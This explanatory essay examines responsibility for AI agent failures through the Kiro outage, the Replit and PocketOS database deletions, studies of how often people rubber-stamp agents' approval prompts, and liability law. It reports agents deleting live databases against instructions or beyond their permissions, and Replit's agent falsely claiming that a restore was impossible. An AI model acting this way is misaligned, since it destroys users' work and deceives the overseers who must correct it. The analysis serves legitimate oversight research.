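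Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error" and said it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual changes. It also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default. In its public statement, Amazon also disputed the scale of the problem. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. The company denied the Financial Times' claim that a second event had affected AWS.

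Amazon is right about permissions, and much the same is true of the token at PocketOS. But permissions explain only why Kiro could delete the environment, not why it treated deletion as a reasonable way to make the changes. A conventional tool with the same permissions would have deleted the environment only if someone had told it to, so the comparison with "any developer tool" leaves out part of the cause.

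The word "user" also obscures Amazon's part. Amazon developed and deployed Kiro, and employed the engineers who used it. Its leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption closely. Amazon also sells Kiro to customers, who might hesitate to buy an agent that deletes working systems.

In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) call the outage a clear moral crumple zone, in which an engineer took the blame for a sequence of actions that nobody could have interrupted. That is only partly convincing. Even if nobody could have stopped Kiro midway, someone could have restricted its permissions beforehand. Amazon also did not publicly name the engineer, and the reports mention no punishment. After the outage, it changed its procedures to require peer review for access to live systems, rather than just warning one employee. The "user error" label protected Kiro's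 reputation, but there is little evidence that it harmed a particular person.

The argument resumed in March 2026 after a series of outages on Amazon's website and app. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes internal documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. CNBC reported that the reference was deleted before a meeting about the outages, either to correct the document or to hide something. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user error have a "broader impact than it should have". This explanation is better than the one Amazon gave for Kiro because the company acknowledges that a well-designed system should limit the damage from one person's mistake.

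### How overseers and onlookers see the same choice

Some companies give the overseer very few options, which may be safer but can weaken the reason for having a person there. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects the overseer's sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants each watched ten short videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. After each video, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the participant's group. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all. The AI never removed the correct action in the first nine flights. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash.

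Participants with one available action felt less responsible than any other group. They also felt that they had contributed less to the outcome and understood less about it, although everyone saw the same kind of video and instrument readings. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly. People can apparently lose most of their options and still feel responsible, as long as they still have a real choice. Participants' ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly, even when they felt less responsible themselves as overseers.

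Participants with only one action also chose correctly more often, while reducing six actions to four or two brought no detectable improvement. Restricting the actions therefore made the drone safer only when it left the overseer with nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might add "pseudo-choices" to keep an overseer nominally responsible. The option to reject every action was probably a pseudo-choice, since it could not solve the drone's problem. Participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

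The results show how responsible participants felt, not whether they deserved blame. Most participants were new to the task, and no real drone was at risk. Those with more options had also made more mistakes in the earlier flights, which may partly explain why they felt more responsible.

Merely having the option to take control can increase the blame people receive for an AI's mistakes. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, a 2024 paper in the journal *Cognition*, reports several experiments, summarized in Dinerstein's *The Illusion of Control* (2024). In one, 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into another car and badly hurt both drivers. Half learned that the car could only drive itself, and the others that it also had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. The second group condemned the owner more and considered the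 manufacturer less liable, though still more liable than the owner. The paper reports the same pattern for a surgical robot, an AI that read X-rays and one that picked stocks.

A further experiment with 454 Americans suggests why. When a car had a manual mode, participants saw its owner as more of a cause of the accident and found it easier to imagine the owner preventing it. They blamed the owner more even when they knew the AI was safer than a human driver. This seems unfair, because letting the safer driver drive is a sensible choice. In another experiment, most people wanted a manual mode even if it cost 10% more and they drove worse than the car. A manufacturer can therefore sell customers a feature they want that also makes them look more culpable after an accident.

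Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that an employee whose only task is to click "approve" may feel little responsibility for what an agent does, while customers and managers blame that employee for having had the approval button. Nobody seems to have tested both reactions in the same setting, but mock jurors have also shifted some of an AI's blame onto its user.

### When a supervisor should answer for an agent

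There are good reasons to hold supervisors responsible. Elish herself considers it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. A supervisor may also be the only person who can stop a harm in time. If supervisors never had to answer for inattention, they would have less reason to be careful and would get no credit when they were.

A supervisor can also be responsible for an earlier decision. Nolan describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, let Anthropic's Claude Code update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete and erased a live database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". By letting it both plan and carry out the changes, he had removed checks that should have prevented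 the deletion. A similar legal principle covers people who put themselves in a position where they can't avoid doing harm. Drunk drivers, for example, can't use their slow reactions as an excuse, because they chose to drive.

This argument assumes that the supervisor could choose how much to delegate, as Grigorev could. An employee has much less choice if a manager switches off the agent's confirmation requests or sets a workload that leaves no time to read them, and the manager should then answer for more of the result.

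According to Medsker and Virmani, real oversight requires that the supervisor know why the agent proposes an action, what data it used and whether the action is reversible, and have enough time to consider this. The supervisor's power to refuse must also be built into the system, not just stated in a policy that the agent can ignore. The Air France crash suggests that supervisors also need skill, since those pilots had the power to recover the plane but little practice at doing so.

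| Person | Information | Time | Skill | Power to stop the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France pilots | Confusing alarms | About four minutes | Two of the three had flown mostly automated planes | Yes |
| Uber operator | A clear view of the road | Two to four seconds, if attentive | Training that covered jaywalkers | Yes |
| Drone participant, last flight | Video and instrument readings | Up to seven seconds | A short introduction | None |
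| Engineer using Kiro | Not public | Possibly none after the deletion began | Not public | Only beforehand, by limiting Kiro's access |

Vasquez does worst on this comparison because she had all four and chose not to use them, though Uber had good reason to expect that some operators would do the same. The drone participants deserved no blame for the last crash, however responsible they felt.

For software agents, information may be the hardest requirement to meet. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure, such as an agent exceeding its authority or misreporting what it had done. Users thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who had not, which suggests that practice helps. The survey recorded users' impressions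 and did not test what they would catch. Still, a company should not assume that an employee told to watch an agent will notice its worst failures. A recorded approval is also weak evidence of control, because users approve most of what agents request.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Courts can hold both the supervisor and the company responsible. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, between the driver and Tesla. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-intersection and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

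Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, since he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it was not designed and had exaggerated what it could do. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

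0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The verdict treats the driver's distraction and the company's design as parts of the same failure, which the criminal proceedings in Tempe did not do. It also shows that the party with most of the fault may not have to pay the most. But such cases are slow and expensive. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and few victims of a software agent could afford a comparable case.

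### The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns much of the responsibility before any crash happens. Regulators can authorize a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Each authorized car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person is generally immune from prosecution for driving offenses such as speeding or running a red light, but they remain responsible for other matters, such as having insurance.

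The act also limits when a car can hand control back. The car must give the user-in-charge a warning they can notice and enough time to take over, and it must deal safely with the situation if they do not respond. A user who ignores the warning can lose immunity when that time runs out. These rules give the user some of the information and time that the Air France pilots lacked, and make it harder for a company to pass responsibility to a person just before a crash.

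If the car breaks the rules, regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorization. Hiding safety information from regulators can be a crime for the company. The act also restricts misleading marketing of cars as self-driving, and such marketing was part of the complaint against Tesla. Under an earlier law, injured people can generally claim from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

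The act would not have protected Vasquez, because a test car that needs a safety driver does not qualify as self-driving, and the person watching it keeps a driver's responsibilities. A company could avoid some of its duties by keeping a human monitor and never seeking authorization, though it could not then market the car as self-driving. The system is also largely untested, because the government planned to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

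A legislature could apply the same approach to AI agents by making developers responsible for the tasks they certify an agent can do unsupervised. The supervisor would remain responsible for other tasks, if they had real control. This would be harder than regulating cars, because an agent's tasks vary far more than car journeys do. The British act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but there is no agreed equivalent for an agent that can both edit databases and pay invoices.

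## What visible guardrails prevent and whom they protect

Companies that deploy AI agents usually add guardrails, which are measures meant to keep the agents within bounds. A guardrail can stop a harmful act, but some that look reassuring prevent very little. Companies can also use guardrails to show customers, regulators or a court that they took care, and after a failure someone can use the guardrails as an excuse.

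If the furniture wholesaler whose agent wrongly paid $48,000 had written "never pay more than $5,000 without asking" into the agent's rules, the rule might have stopped the payment. If it hadn't, the wholesaler could still have shown the rule to auditors and said that the agent disobeyed it. If the wholesaler had instead told its bank to refuse any payment above $5,000 from the agent, the bank would have blocked the payment whatever the agent did.

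| Guardrail | What it prevents | What it signals | Who tends to answer for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Some harmful acts, if the model follows it | Its writer thought about the danger | The agent, in the company's account; the deployer, if it relied on the rule alone |
| Approval prompt | Acts that an attentive person recognizes as harmful | A human is in charge | The person who clicked "approve" |
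| Access limit | Acts outside the limit, if someone set it correctly | Often little, because outsiders rarely see it | Whoever set the limit or granted the access |
| Disclaimer | Harm to users who read it and then check the agent's work | The company knows the agent makes mistakes | The user |

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a program, and had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The agent deleted his production database anyway, then told him that he could not restore an earlier version. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that he tried the restore and it worked.

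The freeze was only an instruction. It could influence the model's next step, but apparently nothing in Replit's system checked that step against the freeze. An enforced freeze would have removed the agent's permission to change the live database, so the same deletion command would have failed with an error.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reports that Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring earlier versions, and started work on a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Tom's Hardware understood Masad to mean that a code freeze would hold in future. Separate databases prevent this kind of accident, and better recovery tools limit the damage if one happens. The planning mode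 would enforce a restriction that Lemkin had given the agent only as an instruction.

Masad's response also sensibly placed responsibility on Replit, which controlled both the agent and its access to the database. Separation is harder to maintain when several companies are involved. PocketOS also had a separate staging environment, but its agent found a token that worked on the live system. An access limit can therefore fail if the agent can reach credentials that bypass it.

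Written rules are still useful, partly because no permission setting can express an instruction such as "delete only the records that the customer asked us to delete". Their wording also matters. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, a flat ban on cheating worked better than a reminder to be fair. But an agent that obeys a rule 999 times out of 1,000 still breaks it once, and a single deletion can ruin a company. It makes sense to use written rules for matters of judgment and enforced limits for acts that nobody can undo.

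Enforced limits also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent from the rest of a computer or network, as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability. People may also loosen limits that block too much useful work.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person agrees to the next step, so its protection depends on how well that person recognizes a bad request. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of these prompts. The figure rose to 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

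A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. An experiment that Anthropic describes in the August article is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

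Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. Out of 100 dangerous commands, the testers would have let through about 86, and the automated check would have let through 11. Anthropic has since made the check the default for many customers, replacing most prompts.

Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when it runs with fewer interruptions, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. The check also did somewhat worse in an earlier evaluation, missing 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user wanted. In March, Anthropic conceded that the check was arguably a step backward for anyone who reviews every action carefully, but the August experiment suggests that few people do, at least after dozens of prompts.

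*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so they probably review requests less carefully than these figures suggest.

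Even users who read approval prompts carefully may have too little information to decide well. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

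People reject more of an agent's requests when approval prompts are few and in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request.

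Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. "Never" rules blocked every action they covered, but participants seldom chose them.

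| What people had to judge | Share approved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts in Claude Code, August 2026 | 97% |
| Plans proposed by Claude Code | 61% |
| A planted dangerous command (Anthropic's testers) | 86% |
| Excessive actions, when asked about every action (Yan) | 40% |
| Excessive actions, after choosing "ask" as a rule (Yan) | 67% |

These figures come from different people and tasks, so the comparison is rough. The excessive actions in Yan's study were also milder than a dangerous command, and some were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone allowed. Users who reject a plan may also just prefer another design. Still, the figures suggest that people exercise more judgment over a plan or a plainly described consequence than over the fiftieth line of code.

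The participants who set rules in Yan's experiment blocked less than the other groups but reported about as much control. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, though the experiment did not test this. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rule-setting group, which makes the comparison less reliable than if everyone had been assigned at random.

Approval prompts can therefore shift responsibility to users without protecting them much. After an accident, a developer or employer can point to a log showing that a named person approved the action. But a developer that knows from its own data that users approve 97% of requests can hardly claim it expected them to catch every mistake. Replacing the prompts with an automated check weakens the excuse further, because the developer built the check and the user no longer approves each step. Anthropic still recommends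 that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which leaves users with some of the responsibility for the worst accidents.

### Disclaimers and false reassurance

A disclaimer warns that an agent can make mistakes and leaves the user to find them. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes a research review that treats such labels as a weak safeguard for the AI advisers that organizations offer. Showing users a label is no evidence that they will check the agent's answers.

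More intrusive warnings make people more likely to notice a problem with an agent, but most still don't. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. About 9% of those shown a single warning at the start noticed a problem, compared with 20% of those shown a reminder beside every answer and 25% of those interrupted by an alert. The paper reports its group sizes inconsistently, so the ranking of the warnings is more reliable than the exact percentages.

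Many of the people who saw the more visible warnings but missed the problem trusted the agent more afterwards. Some said the alerts made them feel safer. A warning can therefore backfire when someone takes it as a sign that the system will catch any danger.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, just over half of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission when safeguards limited risky actions. The World Economic Forum's *Risk Compensation* describes similar behavior in a virtual-reality experiment, where roofers took 55% more risk when fully equipped with safety gear. Granting permissions more readily is reasonable if the safeguard is an enforced limit, but dangerous if it is only a written rule that the user mistakes for one.

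Disclaimers also protect companies less than they might hope. Air Canada was held liable despite linking to the correct policy, and a contractual disclaimer like Anysphere's does not bind people outside the contract.

### Visible guardrails and blame

Guardrails might also change whom onlookers blame. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people blame a human teammate more because the AI seems constrained. If so, a bank that publicizes the strict limits on its lending AI could lead people to blame its loan officers more for an unexplained mistake. Carro and Lagnado's hacking cases also suggest such a shift in blame.

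This prediction is an inference. Nyilasy and colleagues did not vary guardrails in any of their four studies. No known experiment compares how people assign blame when they are told about an AI's guardrail and when it is hidden from them. The experiments on self-driving cars with a manual mode are similar, but a manual mode gives the owner more control without restraining the car.

There are also reasons to doubt the prediction. In one of the three studies in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), the researchers tried to change how autonomous an AI seemed to participants and failed. A company's description of its guardrails might have as little effect. Participants' explanations suggested that how much they blamed an AI depended mostly on whether they thought a machine could be blamed at all.

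When a guardrail fails, people might also blame the company that advertised it, as happened to Anysphere after the PocketOS deletion. Researchers could test both possibilities by giving several groups the same deletion story with different guardrails and asking each group to rate how much blame the agent, user, deployer and developer each deserve.

### Guardrails as evidence in court

In a negligence case, a defendant can present a guardrail as proof of reasonable care. The plaintiff can use the same guardrail to help prove that the harm was foreseeable, by arguing that people guard only against dangers they have thought of. An existing guardrail may also show that the precaution was only a small burden, which matters under Learned Hand's formula.

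Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions from its dashboard could help either Railway or a plaintiff. Railway could say that the delay shows its concern for customers' data. A plaintiff could say that Railway evidently knew that customers delete things by mistake and was able to delay deletions, so it had little reason to leave the API without the same protection. Similarly, PocketOS's written rules show that Crane took the danger of destructive commands seriously, but a critic could ask why he relied on a text that the agent could disregard.

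American courts generally let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety rules, but they do not treat the breach as negligence in itself. If they did, a company with strict rules could be worse off than a competitor with none. The risk that a company's own rules will be used against it is therefore a poor reason to avoid guardrails. A company without guardrails would usually find it harder to prove that it had been careful, and the plaintiff could still use publicized accidents at other companies to show that the harm was foreseeable.

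Switching off a guardrail is riskier than never having one, especially if other people had come to rely on it. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a railroad had voluntarily kept a watchman at a road crossing. A train hit a truck there after the watchman failed to give a timely warning, injuring a passenger who knew the crossing was usually guarded. A federal appeals court held the railroad liable, although it might have had no duty to provide a watchman. A software company that tells customers its agent always asks before deleting, then removes that step without telling them, could face a similar argument.

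The reason for switching off a guardrail also matters, as does what replaces it. Uber had a real engineering reason to disable Volvo's automatic braking, but its own software was a poor substitute. The same considerations apply to LASST's claim, reported by Lotz, that OpenAI disabled cyber guardrails. Removing a safeguard to measure a dangerous ability can be legitimate if the test environment is secure enough to contain the model.

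Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars a plaintiff from proving negligence or a defect by pointing to guardrails that a company added after an accident, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix dangerous products. The plaintiff can use those guardrails for some other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. The rule would probably cover Replit's separation of databases. A court might well let a jury hear Masad's statement that the deletion "should never be possible," though, because the statement was not itself a guardrail.

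### Legal rewards for safety frameworks

Following accepted practice is ordinarily good evidence of care, but not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's opinion held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, although most tugs did not carry radios. Some legislators want to give AI companies more certainty by protecting those that follow a recognized safety framework.

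Texas has done so in its AI act, in force since January 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says one of the act's defenses protects anyone who substantially complies with the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or with a similar standard. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) is narrower, because it also requires the company to have discovered the violation through an internal review. A company that follows the framework on paper but never looks for violations would not qualify for this defense.

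Other parts of the act are more generous to companies. A company also has a defense if it discovers a violation through testing, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through feedback from someone who believes a violation occurred. A complaint might count as such feedback. The act presumes that a defendant used reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. Only the attorney general can sue under it, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem, document the fix and make any necessary changes to its internal policies.

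The act would seldom apply to an accident like the one at Replit. It mainly prohibits intentional conduct, such as deploying AI to discriminate unlawfully or encourage crime. Its defenses apply only to the attorney general's claims, so a victim could still sue for negligence.

The protection for violations found through testing could encourage companies to test. A test that reveals a danger creates a record that a plaintiff may later use, so a company's lawyers have some reason to prefer that nobody runs it. That reason largely disappears if honest testing cannot increase the company's liability. It would therefore be better to protect companies that look for faults and fix them than companies that have merely adopted a framework.

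Critics worry that such laws will reward paperwork. For example, Illinois bill SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for certain catastrophes. Munis reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026) that these include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and more than $1 billion in property damage. According to PPC Land, a developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model.

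Munis writes that the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plan. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said it set the bar "very low", since companies engaged in highly dangerous activities can normally be liable without intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called publication a very weak requirement in exchange for nearly complete protection. OpenAI supported the bill, saying its approach would reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available. Anthropic opposed the bill. Experts told Munis in April that it was unlikely to pass.

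The critics of SB 3444 are right, because a developer could publish a careful protocol, negligently fail to follow it and keep its protection. But a framework can be useful if it leads a company to examine what its agents can access. The Texas act lets the attorney general request a description of a company's monitoring and user safeguards after a complaint, but a high-level description might not reveal much. Asking for the agent's permissions and for test records showing that its limits held would make it harder to win protection with policy documents alone.

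## What pressure does to people who must answer for failures

Laws that reward safety frameworks, like liability in general, assume that people who expect to answer for a failure will be more careful. After an agent does damage, much depends on incident response, which means detecting, stopping, investigating, disclosing and repairing the failure, and keeping it from happening again. Pressure may improve this work, but it also gives people a reason to hide what happened. Little research has examined this at AI companies, so the best evidence comes from psychology, medicine, aviation and data security.

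### When accountability improves judgment

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know before they form a judgment that they will have to explain it. The audience should be well informed, have a good reason to ask, and care about accuracy and more about how people reached the judgment than about the result. People should not know the audience's views in advance. Tetlock was blunter in an interview published in Government Executive (2017): "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

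People who must answer for their decisions have easier ways to cope than thinking carefully. If they know what their audience thinks, they can agree with it, and if they have already committed themselves, they can defend what they did. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested this with 325 people who gave their opinions on capital punishment and three other political issues. Some answered anonymously, while the rest expected to defend their opinions to someone liberal, someone conservative or someone whose views they did not know. People who knew their audience's views moved toward them. Those with an unknown audience weighed more sides of each issue, provided that they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position. Those who had already taken a position tended to use their thoughts to justify it.

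Participants risked only an awkward conversation, but professionals can behave similarly. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, found that accountability could lead them to emphasize information that the people they answered to would accept, even when it was not the most accurate. By this reasoning, questioning an agent's permissions before launch should work better than holding an inquiry after a deletion, when everyone involved has something to defend.

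There is weaker evidence for the advice to judge people on their method instead of their results. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which judging people on their method improved their judgment in simple tasks but not in complex ones. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their method, though the second group shared more useful knowledge. But forecasters get frequent feedback. A company whose agents rarely cause disasters learns little from a year without one, so judging its managers only on results would often reward luck.

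### Defending a failed decision

Pressure can also make it harder to abandon a bad decision. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, 240 business students managed a company's research budget. Some chose which of two divisions to fund and then learned that it had done badly. Others learned that a previous manager had made that choice, with the same result. Each student then divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students who had made the first choice gave the failing division an average of $13.1 million, while those who had inherited it gave $9.4 million. Staw called this escalating commitment.

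Staw varied personal responsibility but not accountability to an audience. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw that added that accountability. Decision-makers committed the most resources to a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a skeptical board. A manager who approved an AI agent's access and now fears dismissal is in much the same position.

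The effect may be weaker than these early results suggest. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) repeated Staw's experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for the effect.

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways to reduce people's commitment to a failing course of action. The most effective were making a bad result less threatening, setting a minimum target in advance, and judging people on how they decided. The last remedy is doubtful, because two later close replications found that holding people accountable for either their method or their results had no effect. Setting a minimum target is easy to try. A deployer could decide beforehand that one unauthorized deletion will end an agent's access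 to live data, so that nobody would have to admit a mistake to switch the agent off.

### Error reports in hospitals

An organization can respond only to failures it knows about. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, published by Psych Safety, summarizes a 1990s study of medication errors in eight hospital units by Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson. Over six months, investigators checked charts, visited the units and collected confidential reports. They detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days. Units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Edmondson had expected units with better leaders to make fewer errors.

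Edmondson's explanation was that staff in well-led units were more willing to report errors. One result supports her particularly well. The correlation with good coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that they also found in the charts. With only eight units, a correlation of 0.31 could easily be chance. A researcher who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results also ranked the units by openness, and his ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

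Good units still had more errors after adjusting for how sick their patients were. A more serious problem is that Edmondson could not separate errors made from errors detected. Open units may also make fewer mistakes. In the review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, four of six studies linked positive safety attitudes to fewer medication errors, though some relied on nurses' own estimates. The two findings are compatible because a unit can make fewer errors and report a larger share of them.

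Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* describes a study of 54 Belgian nursing teams. The researchers argue that a safe unit needs both firm safety protocols and constructive responses to errors. A head nurse who enforces the protocols harshly may stop hearing about violations.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration responded by creating a national system for reporting near misses, but pilots hesitated to confess to an agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

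A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA removes the names and shares the lesson. The FAA can still record a violation if it learns of it from another source, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment for reporting their own mistakes, and they filed about 15 reports a year. After a new law made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them, controllers filed 980 in the first year. The increase almost certainly reflects greater willingness to report, since the number of mistakes is very unlikely to have risen so much so quickly.

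It is much harder to show that the reports prevented crashes. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but airlines also gained collision alarms, terrain warnings and better simulators, and no comparable country went without reports. The reports are also a biased sample, because pilots have most reason to seek protection when someone else has probably noticed the violation. Mistakes that nobody saw may still go unreported.

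### Open disclosure at the University of Michigan

Hospitals have often feared that admitting errors to patients would invite lawsuits. In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began admitting fault and offering compensation when its own investigation found an error. When it found none, it explained why and defended itself in court if necessary. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007.

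| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Closed claims that led to payment | 50.5% | 42.8% |

The program may not deserve all the credit. Michigan had limited malpractice suits in 1994, claims were falling across the state in the later years, and the study had no comparison hospital. Richard Boothman, who led the program, also co-wrote the study. But the hospital's claim rate was flat until 2001 and then fell, although its actuaries had predicted it would stay flat. In 2018 Kachalia and other colleagues studied similar programs in Massachusetts, with comparison hospitals. Claims and legal costs improved at some hospitals and worsened at none. The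 safest conclusion is that a hospital can be candid about its errors without paying more.

Incident reports from staff to the hospital's risk managers also rose, from 2,660 in fiscal year 2001 to 15,186 in 2007. Disclosure to patients evidently did not deter staff from reporting, although the rise had begun before the program.

However, the hospital paid a smaller share of claims than before the program, which could mean that fewer claims had merit or that it was still rejecting some valid ones. It also generally settled in its own name, which mostly kept individual doctors out of a national database of malpractice payments. This made it safer for doctors to be candid but left future employers with less information about them.

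An apology may work less well without an offer of money. Many American states bar patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, found that these laws did not reduce malpractice suits overall and increased the risk of a suit for doctors who seldom operate.

### Laws that require companies to disclose data breaches

Between 2003 and 2018, every American state passed a law requiring organizations to notify people whose personal data they had exposed. The laws could reduce identity theft because people who receive a notice can freeze their credit or close accounts, and because companies may invest in security to avoid having to send one.

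*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare states before and after they adopted such laws. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%. Breaches caused at most about 35% of identity theft with a known source, so identity theft overall fell by roughly 2%.

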